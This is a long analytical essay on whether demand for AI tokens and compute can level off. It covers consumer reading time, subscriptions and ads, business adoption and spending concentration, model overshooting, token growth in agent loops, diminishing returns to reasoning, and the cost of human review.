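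An hour of reading a day comes to about 650,000 tokens a month. Counting only output tokens, that costs $6.50 at GPT-6 Sol's list price and 32 cents at GPT-6 Luna's. For 8 billion people, the annual bill would be about $620 billion with Sol and $31 billion with Luna. Once people are reading as much as they want, they don't buy more text when the price drops, so revenue falls in proportion to the price.

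This caps how many words people read, but not the compute needed to produce them, which also depends on the model, the length of its input and its hidden reasoning. But producing text for people to read can't keep requiring more chips unless the compute per word keeps growing.

### How many people use AI, and how many pay?

ChatGPT's weekly users grew by half in a year, from 800 million in October 2025 (Blanco, *La estrategia de Altman para los mil millones de usuarios*, 2026) to 1.2 billion in late September 2026 (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). The year before, they had more than tripled from 250 million. The absolute gain also shrank, from 550 million people to 400 million. OpenAI had hoped to reach 1 billion in early 2026 but took until the summer because competition slowed its growth, according to media reports cited in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active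 users* (2026).

Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up 350 million, or 54%, from a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Over the same year, the number of tokens that developers bought directly from Google rose much faster, from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion a minute.

About 6 billion people are online, and a fifth of them use ChatGPT each week. Even if everyone online used it, the number of users would only grow fivefold.

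A larger share of ChatGPT's users now pay. ChatGPT has over 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI reported 50 million in February, but Faisal notes that this figure left out business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives more than 9 million paying business users for February, which brings the total to about 59 million. On that basis, subscribers grew by about 70% in nine months while weekly users grew by a third, and the share of weekly users who pay rose from 6.6% to 8.3%. These are rough estimates, because OpenAI mostly publishes round numbers with "more than" in front of them.

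### Is each person using more?

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence. In it, Aaron Chatterji, Tom Cunningham and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's usage data. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. People sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier, and the number of messages grew faster than the number of users. People who signed up at the same time also sent more messages as the months passed. This could be because the models improved or because people gradually found new things to ask.

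The study's figures imply just under four messages a day for each weekly user. If the average answer was 400 tokens long, which is a guess, a typical user spent about four minutes a day reading answers, and ChatGPT produced about 12 million tokens a second in total. That output would have to grow about 160-fold to reach the ceiling of an hour a day for everyone.

People will probably run out of things to ask AI long before they run out of time to read the answers. They mostly ask for help with particular problems, such as a recipe, a symptom or a difficult email, and few people have enough of those to fill an hour every day.

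The study ends in mid-2025, but consumers still seem to be asking more. In October 2026, Google's chief executive said search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Most people online already used Google, so much of this growth probably comes from more queries per person, though some of it may just be follow-up questions to AI answers.

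Falling token prices have little direct effect on consumer demand, because free users and subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay nothing extra to ask another question. They benefit from cheaper tokens only if the provider raises its usage limits or gives them a better model.

### OpenAI's stalled revenue

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's internal expectations. These figures come from anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

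*TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) shows a similar slowdown in a separate estimate, with revenue growing only 1.9% between October 2 and November 25. But the starting date makes the slowdown look sharper, because the same tracker shows a 9% jump in the eight days before October 2. Revenue grew 11.5% in the two months from September 24.

The $50 billion covers businesses and developers as well as consumers. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that spending by both individuals and companies grew less than OpenAI had planned. It attributes the shortfall to GPT-6.2's cool reception and strong new models from Anthropic and Google. If customers are switching to those rivals, the shortfall is weak evidence that consumer demand as a whole is saturated.

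Flat fees are a more lasting problem. As 虎嗅网 points out, a subscriber on the $20 ChatGPT Plus plan who uses it more raises OpenAI's costs but not its revenue. A hundred million subscribers at $20 a month would bring in $24 billion a year, and all 1.2 billion weekly users paying that much would bring in $288 billion. That is well under half of the $733 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic would together need to justify their valuations, even on Peterson's more lenient assumptions.

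OpenAI therefore needs some people to pay far more than $20. In September it introduced a $500 plan with 25 times the usage of Plus, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). The price per unit of usage is the same as on Plus, so OpenAI is betting that some individuals want 25 times as much AI, though many of them probably want it for work. In December, 虎嗅网 reports, OpenAI's president told staff that revenue, and how soon it arrives, would replace the number of users as the company's most important measure.

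### Video, voice and generated worlds

Text takes far less compute per minute of a person's attention than other media do. In October 2025, OpenAI charged developers $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 and 10 cents per second for video from its Sora 2 model. Enough text for a minute of reading therefore cost about a third of a cent, while a minute of video cost $6, roughly 1,700 times as much. Profit margins may differ, but most of a gap that size must come from compute.

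At that price, an hour of new video a day would cost $10,800 a month. The price would have to fall about 500-fold before a $20 subscription could cover it.

Making a film with AI takes the same compute whether ten people watch it or ten million, so compute grows with viewing time only if each viewer gets their own video or the video responds to what the viewer does. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, does the latter, generating a world frame by frame as the user moves through it.

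If everyone spent an hour a day in such a world, an average of 333 million people would be in one at any moment. If each of them needed a whole chip, that would take about 100 times the 3.4 million Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. One chip per person is an invented figure, and better software would reduce it. But the calculation shows that interactive video could use many more chips than are now planned.

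It is uncertain whether people want generated video and worlds. They already spend hours a day on television, games and short videos, so they have time for them. But generated worlds would have to compete with existing entertainment, which costs almost nothing to show to one more person. People's hours of attention are also limited, so video would raise the limit on consumer demand without removing it.

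Voice raises it much less. People speak more slowly than they read, but OpenAI's voice models use 20 audio tokens for each second of generated speech, according to its documentation, about three times as many tokens per second as a person reads. Voice could have a larger effect by adding hours of use, since people can talk to an AI model while they drive or cook.

### Agents that nobody watches

A personal agent can keep working while its owner sleeps, so the owner's reading speed and attention don't limit how much compute it uses. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what its Dots agents can do, such as noticing a rise in an internet bill, requesting a refund when a recently bought TV goes on sale, and watching for apartments that fit a budget. Individuals needed a plan costing at least $100 a month to get Dots until December 2026, when Plus subscribers got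 them too (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

The product exists, but it is too new for us to know how much people will use it. OpenAI's existing agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had over 35 million weekly users in September, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and both products are mainly for work.

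Cheaper tokens could raise consumer demand by making heavy use of agents affordable. Suppose an agent reads 100 web pages a day at 10,000 tokens each. That is a million tokens, about 46 times what its owner could read in an hour. At GPT-6 Sol's price for fresh input, this costs $60 a month, three times the price of a Plus subscription. At GPT-6 Luna's price it costs $3, so OpenAI could include it in the subscription and still make money.

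Consumer demand is then limited by the number of errands worth doing. A household has only a few bills to check and rarely buys a TV. An agent watching for apartments can use any number of tokens, but checking every minute is hardly more useful than checking every hour. Agents could do far more for someone who runs a small business or has a long-running project, so the case for unlimited personal demand looks much like the case for business demand.

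### Can advertising pay for free use?

Eleven out of twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing, so their use can grow only as far as someone else will pay for it. OpenAI's ads reached annualized revenue of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief put the figure at $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The $3 billion figure extrapolates a full year from sales on one of the year's busiest shopping days, and it is still only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue.

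ChatGPT's ad business has plenty of room to grow. Google's search business took in $63 billion in the third quarter, and ChatGPT's ads, at the $2 billion annual rate, bring in less than 1% as much. But The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reports that OpenAI has had to cut its ad prices. Companies worldwide spend a little over $1 trillion a year on advertising, and much of ChatGPT's ad revenue will come from money they now spend with Google and Meta.

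Ads bring in $2 billion a year, or about $1.70 per weekly user. Generating enough text for a user to read for four minutes a day, with eight input tokens for every output token, costs about 70 cents a year at GPT-6 Luna's list prices and $14 at GPT-6 Sol's. Ads can already pay for ordinary questions to a small model like Luna, but they would have to earn about eight times as much per user to pay for a better model like Sol.

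Ads are a poor fit for agents, because advertisers pay for human attention and no one is watching while an agent works overnight. OpenAI could instead charge shops a commission when an agent buys something. Keverenge reports that subscribers in the US can already approve purchases by their Dots, but any estimate of how much revenue commissions could bring in is still a guess.

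## Can business demand run out?

A company can use AI wherever its staff work with information, so its demand has no limit as clear as the hours in a reader's day. Business demand could still level off if every company that wants AI has it, if companies run out of work worth giving it, or if cheap models become good enough for nearly everything.

### How many businesses use AI?

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten because they count different things. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Its latest figure is 25.0%, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), up from about 18% at the end of 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). Ramp measures the share of its business customers that paid for AI during the month, which was 56.8% in October. The consulting firm McKinsey asks whether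 organizations regularly use AI in even one business function, and nearly nine in ten respondents to its survey said theirs did. But 36% of respondents worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributes the low official figures to the bureau's old question, which asked only about AI used to produce goods and services. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in "any business function". A large gap remains between Ramp's figures and the bureau's, probably because Ramp's customers include so many startups and technology companies. Ramp's count also misses some AI use, such as use through free tools and employees' personal accounts.

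Adoption is still growing by every measure that researchers track over time. The table compares Ramp's September figures with Gallup's surveys of US employees each August. The Gallup figures come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses on Ramp that pay for AI | 43.8% | 55.9% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 45% | 53% |
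| Employees who use it at least a few times a week | 23% | 32% |
| Employees who use it daily | 10% | 16% |

Daily use grew by 60% and occasional use by only 18%, so people who had already tried AI were using it more often.

Growth in AI adoption has slowed among some businesses. In Ramp's data, the share of information companies that pay for AI stayed at about 80% between August and September 2026, while the share rose 1.9 percentage points to 43.2% in construction and 1.6 points to 49.9% in retail. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, AI use did not change significantly between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with fewer than 20 employees, though it rose among larger ones.

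Companies expect AI use to keep growing. In the latest Census figures, 28.2% expect to be using AI within six months. These forecasts have been useful before. EIG, a Washington think tank, notes that expected use began to climb in August 2024, and actual use began growing faster about six months later. Recently the forecasts have been too low. Lichtenberg reports that adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months ago.

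### A few companies pay for most of it

Total business spending on AI depends little on how many businesses use it. Among businesses on Ramp, 1% account for about 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* reports that this concentration has not eased as more businesses start paying.

If the top 1% cut their spending by a quarter, all the other customers together would have to double theirs to make up for it. The top spenders are also likely to make any cuts at the same time. Kharazian describes them as mostly companies in technology, finance and technical services that depend on venture capital, so a shortage of venture funding could hit many of them at once.

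Some of the biggest buyers of tokens use them to run products they sell to others. PYMNTS reports that two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for close to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Developers at many other companies use these tools, so demand comes from more companies than those that buy tokens directly.

In October, the median company in Ramp's top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI, compared with $801 in the top 10% and $16.32 at the median company. Even though these figures exclude companies that pay nothing, the median company spent less per employee than the price of a $20 ChatGPT Plus subscription.

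The table shows what American businesses would spend in a year if they all spent at each of these rates on their roughly 135 million employees.

| Monthly spending per employee | Annual total | Share of US economic output |
|---|---|---|
| $16.32 (median company) | $26 billion | 0.1% |
| $801 (top 10%) | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| $10,200 (top 1%) | $16.5 trillion | 50% |

Most companies can't spend like the top 1%, since that would take half of the economy's output. Spending like the top 10% is conceivable, though very ambitious for an economy full of shops, restaurants and hospitals. For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need $733 billion a year on Peterson's more lenient assumptions, or about $450 a month per American employee. Both companies also sell to consumers and to businesses abroad, so American businesses wouldn't have to provide all of it.

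### Coding and customer support

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. That left less than 15% for all other teams, including sales, marketing, finance and legal.

The growth in customer support teams' spending is the best sign so far that heavy spending can spread beyond coding. Even if total spending had stayed level since June, support teams' spending would have risen 17-fold. But the department figures are new, and spending is so concentrated that a few large companies could have produced much of the increase.

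Demand for AI in customer support also has a ceiling, because it depends on how often customers need help. Suppose a company handles a million support conversations a month, each using 20,000 fresh input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. This would cost $50,000 a month with GPT-6 Sol and $2,500 with GPT-6 Luna. Once AI handles every conversation, a price cut lowers the bill but doesn't increase the number of conversations. Kharazian expects many support teams to choose cheaper, faster models.

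Coding has more room to grow, since most companies have a long list of software they want to build or fix. But Kharazian reports that engineering teams' spending has fallen from its summer highs even though their usage is rising.

Other office work uses far less AI. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* finds that employees most often use AI for writing, research and problem-solving, but those who use it for coding and automation report the largest productivity gains. Most business use also still depends on people being at work, since businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends (Stevens, 2026, *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*).

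The time AI saves gives a rough idea of what these uses are worth. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a national survey in which 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Workers used it during only 6.3% of all work hours, and it saved 2.2% of all work hours. If an employee costs $6,000 a month, 2.2% of their time is worth $132, provided the company finds a good use for it.

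That is eight times what the median paying company spends, so a typical company could spend much more on AI before it stopped being worthwhile. But it is only a sixth of what companies in the top 10% spend. To justify spending that much, most companies would need AI to take over whole pieces of work, as it has begun to do in software.

Many companies don't yet see the benefit in their profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

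Gallup also compares two figures for employees of organizations that have adopted AI: about 65% say it has improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agree that it has transformed how their organization works. Part of the gap arises because the 65% includes mildly positive answers, while the 14% counts only the strongest ones. Only 17% called the effect on their productivity extremely positive.

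### The end of tokenmaxxing

In spring 2026, some technology companies encouraged their staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Meta held an internal competition that rewarded token use. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. By July the practice was fading because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity, according to ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026).

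Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, said large companies' token costs had been doubling "almost every other month". Wang gave the example of a company spending $4 million a month, or $200 for each of 20,000 developers. At that rate, it would be spending $32 million a month six months later, which no manager had planned for.

Wang also saw many companies using Claude Opus for everything, including emails. Some have since looked for software that sends easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to better models. A company can also give each developer a fixed monthly budget, as Dubach's imagined bank does, so that price cuts raise usage but not spending.

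If employees are rewarded for using tokens, their usage is poor evidence of what AI is worth to the company. Growth in the spring therefore probably overstated demand, and some of the later slowdown came from cutting waste. That would be a one-time correction, which would also explain why spending per employee at the top 1% of companies fell in August but reached a new high in October.

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* finds that heavy AI users look for savings at the margin, but their total spending rises faster than their willingness to switch to cheaper products.

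### Are the best models better than most businesses need?

Clayton Christensen, who studied how leading companies lose their markets, called it "overshooting" when products improve beyond what most customers need. Customers then stop paying for better performance and choose by price or convenience. For example, if a small model already sorts a company's email almost perfectly, a model that can prove new theorems is worth little more for that job. Christensen thought overshooting lets cheap competitors take over a market, as Selland (2026) explains in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*

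Selland looked for overshooting in about six weeks of OpenRouter data from August and September 2026. The table shows how tokens were divided between cheap and expensive models, first by input price and then by output price.

| | Under $1 per million tokens | $5 or more per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| By input price | 80% | 3.3% |
| By output price | 57% | 10.5% |

Most work runs on models far below the top of the market, but a small share of tokens can account for a large share of spending. If the 80% of tokens from cheaper models cost an average of 25 cents per million and the 3.3% from expensive models cost $6, customers would spend about the same amount on each group.

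In Selland's data, total use grew 68%, and nearly all the growth went to cheaper models, while customers used expensive models about as much as before. Use of models with input prices of $5 or more fell 34%, but this was because one company cut a popular model's price from $5 to $2, which moved its tokens into a cheaper group. If that model had kept its price, use of expensive models would have risen 2%.

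Selland considers the question unsettled because usage data show which models customers choose, not which ones their work requires. Some customers may pay for the best model out of habit. A direct test would be to set a passing standard for real business tasks in advance, then find the cheapest model that meets it.

Demand for capability differs greatly between tasks. Demirer and colleagues scored the models that OpenRouter's customers were using in late 2025 on an index that combines several tests. The average was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. The best available model scored above 0.7. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) but only 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal work. Yet legal users were among the quickest to adopt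 new models, so a low price doesn't always mean that customers don't care about quality.

Customers' standards also rise as models improve. GPT-4, the best model for about a year, scored 0.24 on the same index, but customers didn't settle for that level even after the price of that performance had fallen steeply. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year. This seriously weakens the idea that models will soon be good enough for everything. But the average price per token hardly changed that year, so the shift doesn't show that customers will pay a large premium for the very best models.

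In Ramp's data, frontier models took 69.5% of businesses' spending on AI models in October, up from 67.7% a month earlier. But Ramp counts Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra as frontier models, and GPT-6 Sol costs only a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra. Many businesses may therefore be paying for a good model at a moderate price.

They were more reluctant to pay for the most expensive model. In its first month, Claude Fable 5 brought in just 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models. It cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Ramp concluded that it marked a new upper limit on what businesses would pay for AI. One month is too short to support that conclusion, because companies need time to test a new model, and a later one might do valuable work that Fable 5 couldn't. The launch does show that being the best model on the market was not enough to win most of the spending quickly.

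Frontier models therefore already overshoot the needs of some tasks, such as translation and simple customer questions, but generally not those of programming. Their share of spending looks high because engineering accounts for so much of the total. If AI spreads to other departments, that share will probably fall even if total spending grows. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that cheaper models, including some designed for particular business uses, are already pushing spending down.

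### A lag or a ceiling?

Most companies may spend little on AI only because they haven't yet learned to use it well. Companies have taken decades to make full use of earlier technologies. Thomas Edison began selling electricity in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories.

Many factories that did switch replaced their steam engine with one large motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that this slow reorganization explains why manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

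Computers also took a long time to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

Businesses' use of AI today fits this pattern. Most employees use it to do their existing jobs a little faster, much as early factories used electricity to turn their old shafts. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrink. It also cites Goldman Sachs research suggesting that companies tend to put off wider job cuts until a recession. If so, some may reorganize around AI only when they have to save money.

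But history can't show that AI will follow the same path. Electricity and computers are famous because they eventually spread everywhere. A technology that only suits a few industries also starts with a few heavy users and many light ones, so uneven adoption of AI could mean either that the light users will catch up or that they will never need much of it.

Earlier plateaus are a reason to be cautious about concluding that business demand has reached its limit. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* found no growth in November 2025, when 45% of businesses paid for AI. It suggested that the effect of the latest model improvements had faded and that another surge would need a major advance, for example in technology. Within a year, adoption had risen by nearly 12 percentage points.

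The median company's spending is also growing faster than it seems. In October it rose by 6%, compared with 1.65% for total AI spending, though Kharazian calls the increase of 93 cents per employee relatively sluggish. At 6% a month, it would double in a year but take five and a half years to reach the $801 that companies in the top 10% spend now.

The best way to tell a lag from a ceiling is to compare companies that started paying for AI at different times. For example, companies that started in 2024 might have spent $50 per employee after one year and $100 after two. If companies that started in 2025 also spend $50 after one year, their spending will probably grow in the same way, and the median is probably low because many companies started late. If the 2024 group is instead still spending $50 after two years, it has probably reached a ceiling, at least with current models. Ramp's records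 could support this comparison, but it would have to be made within each industry, because technology companies started early and also have more work for AI.

The other departments of the companies that spend the most on AI would provide a harder test of whether demand has a ceiling. These companies have money, technical staff and years of experience with AI, so ignorance and lack of skill can't explain low use there for long. If their sales, finance and legal teams still spend very little after another year or two of falling prices and better models, limited demand for AI in those kinds of work becomes the more likely explanation. If their spending rises sharply, as it did in customer support, other companies will probably follow.

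## Do agents and longer reasoning remove the ceiling on usage?

With agents, human reading speed no longer limits usage, because nobody reads most of the tokens agents process. Usage is still limited because extra reasoning has to improve the result enough to justify its cost, and a person or a program has to check the work.

### How one request becomes two million tokens

A simple chatbot takes in a question and writes one reply, while an agent works in a loop. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop into stages. The agent first loads its context, which contains its instructions and a record of everything so far. It then generates reasoning tokens to plan the next step and acts, for example by calling a tool that opens a file or runs a test. It adds the result to the context and starts the loop again.

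Rereading accounts for most of the tokens, because the agent's software sends the model the whole history at every step. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step the model writes 500 tokens, including its reasoning, and the tool returns 2,000, so the context grows by 2,500. Over n steps, the input adds up to:

input tokens = 10,000n + 2,500 × n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The table uses GPT-6 Sol's prices and compares the agent with a model that answers directly.

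| | Direct answer | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 10,000 | 675,000 | 2,350,000 |
| Output tokens | 500 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost without caching | $0.025 | $1.45 | $4.90 |
| Cost with caching | $0.025 | $0.34 | $0.86 |

In the 20-step task, only 57,500 of the input tokens are new. The other 617,500 are repeats, which cost a tenth as much with caching.

Retries add more steps, and a failed attempt usually stays in the context for the agent to reread. Checking and parallel work multiply the total again. Suppose three agents attempt the 20-step task separately, and a fourth reads 30,000 tokens of their results and writes a 1,000-token verdict. The request now takes 2.1 million tokens, about 200 times as many as the direct answer, and costs $1.09 with caching, 43 times as much.

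Real tasks often use more tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on 500 real software problems. On average, a problem took 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), 20 attempts at the same task used between 1.4 million and 14.3 million input tokens each.

These multiples overstate the growth in compute because caching avoids most of the work of reprocessing old text, although each new token still takes more compute when the context is long. In the example, the rise in compute is probably closer to the 43-fold rise in cost than to the 200-fold rise in tokens.

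Better models can also do the same task with fewer tokens. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Yet the average request from coding agents on OpenRouter nearly tripled in length between March and October 2026, so people seem to be giving agents longer jobs faster than models are becoming more efficient.

### Does more reasoning keep paying off?

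*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning models have "no natural saturation point". Earlier kinds of computing, such as search and video streaming, grew more slowly once people had as much as they wanted, and the supply of human writing limited the training data available to earlier language models. A reasoning model can use additional compute for longer chains of thought, wider searches and more self-correction, and can generate its own training data. Wiesner and colleagues expect that even if hardware became 10 times and software 1,000 times more efficient, deeper reasoning and larger deployments would probably absorb the gains.

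The paper shows that models can use more compute, but it has no data on demand, so it doesn't show that buyers will pay for it. It also describes the necessary investment as exponential, so each further improvement may cost several times as much as the last.

How buyers respond depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose that a tenfold increase in reasoning tokens always adds the same amount, v, to the value of a task. With T tokens, one more token is worth v/(T × ln 10). A buyer who keeps adding tokens until the next one is worth only its price, p, will spend:

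p × T = v/ln 10 = 0.43v

The right-hand side no longer contains the price, so if prices fall tenfold, the buyer uses ten times as many tokens and spends the same amount. The table compares this case with cases where returns diminish faster or more slowly.

| Effect of using ten times as many tokens | ε | Tokens after a tenfold price fall | Spending after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the result doubles | 1.43 | 27 times as many | 2.7 times as high |
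| Value rises by a fixed amount | 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| Chance of an error halves | 0.77 | 5.9 times as many | 0.59 times as high |

Token use keeps growing in all three cases, but spending grows only in the first. The first case might describe open-ended work such as drug discovery, where a better result can be worth far more. The third fits most office tasks, because an invoice that is already correct can't be improved. Wiesner and colleagues could therefore be right that usage has no saturation point, even if spending on existing tasks falls.

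The available evidence suggests that returns to extra tokens on a given coding task diminish quickly. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every problem and ranked the runs by cost. Accuracy improved modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept viewing and editing the same files.

This isn't a clean test of extra reasoning, since a run may be long because the agent got stuck. Models that used more tokens were generally more accurate, although Kimi K2 used the most and scored the lowest. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of long runs.

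Some of today's token use is waste that better agents would avoid. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognize a hopeless task and stop.

Companies also have a reason to cap what an agent can spend, since they can't predict the bill. The most expensive of Bai and colleagues' four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and the models systematically underestimated their own token use. Clearer instructions may not solve this. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), token use differed by a factor of 1.34 between repeated runs of the same instructions, and none of the ways of describing the task changed that.

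Sending easy steps to small models saves money without reducing token use. If the steps that make up three quarters of a task's cost move from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6 Luna, which costs a twentieth as much, the bill falls by 71%. The real saving would be somewhat smaller, because Luna can't reuse text that Sol has cached.

A small model can make up for its size by reasoning for longer (He et al.), so using small models may raise token use while reducing compute. For example, a model with a tenth of a larger model's active parameters that writes three times as many tokens needs only about 30% as much compute.

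### Companies that redesign their products

The argument so far takes the task as given. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, instead model companies that redesign their products to use more tokens when tokens get cheaper. Each company chooses how complex to make its AI system, which covers how long it reasons, how much it remembers and how many tools it uses. The paper writes this complexity as d and makes two main assumptions about it:

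benefit = 1 + φ·d^ν, with ν between 0 and 1

tokens per unit of output = 1 + ξ·d

The first means that each increase in complexity helps less than the one before. The second means that token use keeps rising at the same rate. The constants φ and ξ set the size of the two effects.

When the token price falls by 1%, companies produce more and also use more tokens per unit of output. Total spending on tokens rises if these two increases add up to more than 1%. If output rises by 0.4%, for example, tokens per unit must rise by more than 0.6% for spending to rise.

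Zhang and Zhang simulated a market with four AI suppliers and 50 companies that build on their models. When the token price was halved, the simulated companies increased reasoning depth by 45%, memory by 38% and tool use by 25%. The price elasticity was 1.42, so spending rose. The simulation contains no data on how real companies responded to a price cut, so this elasticity follows from the model's assumptions.

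The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that companies can sell as much as they want without lowering their prices. Under that assumption, the elasticity is about 1 + ν once tokens are very cheap, or 1.5 if ν is 0.5. If customers instead want only a fixed amount of the product, companies use extra tokens only to replace labor. The same equations then give an elasticity of 0.75, using the paper's own setting for how much AI contributes to output. In that case, as tokens get cheaper, companies still redesign their systems and use more tokens, but their total spending on tokens falls.

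A later version of the paper, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, uses OpenRouter data. But its estimates of how price affects tokens per request were positive or negative depending on the method, so Zhang and Zhang assumed no effect in the rest of their analysis. Lower prices plausibly do increase tokens per request, since agents would be too expensive for many uses at 2023 prices, but the size of the effect is unknown.

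### AI research as a buyer of compute

AI developers use their own models heavily, and some of their research requires people to read very little of the output. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, which is a guess, they produced about 160 billion tokens. That output would cost about $8 million at GPT-6 Astra's list price.

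A computer could check the final proof, so nobody had to read 160 billion tokens to know that it was right. Mathematics, chip design and some kinds of software suit this approach, because a program can test each result. People in these fields can run more agents without adding human reviewers at the same rate.

Even so, one project of this size uses little of the world's capacity. Ten thousand agents writing 50 tokens a second each produce half a million tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 500 million a second, even with very long requests. About a thousand such projects running at once would use all of that capacity, or fewer if OpenAI's model needs more compute per token than the one in the estimate.

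Research to improve AI itself could use much more compute. Agents can suggest changes to a model faster than people can, but developers have to train models to find out whether the changes work. Each idea worth testing therefore creates demand for training compute as well as tokens. The ideas that work may also lead to better agents, which suggest more ideas.

Developers' demand for research compute has no obvious limit except their budgets. OpenAI spent about $8.3 billion on research compute in 2025, slightly more than on running models for its users, according to Epoch AI figures that Zhang and Zhang cite. That money has to come from customers or from investors who expect future customers. Cheaper compute lets a developer run more experiments on the same research budget.

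### Errors and review

Long tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 200-step task only 13%. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% brings the 200-step task up to 82%. Agents do better than this when they can test and correct their work.

More reliable agents need fewer retries, so they use fewer tokens on tasks they could already do. They also make longer tasks worth attempting, which increases token use. The second effect probably matters more now, given how quickly agents' requests have grown.

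When no program can test the result, a person has to review it, and cheaper tokens don't make that person faster. Suppose an employee who costs $40 an hour takes 15 minutes to review the work of the four agents in the earlier example. The review costs $10 and the tokens cost $1.09, so tokens make up about a tenth of the total. If the price elasticity of demand for finished tasks is 2 and tokens can't replace the reviewer, the same calculation as for coal in the cost of iron gives an elasticity of demand for tokens of only about 0.2.

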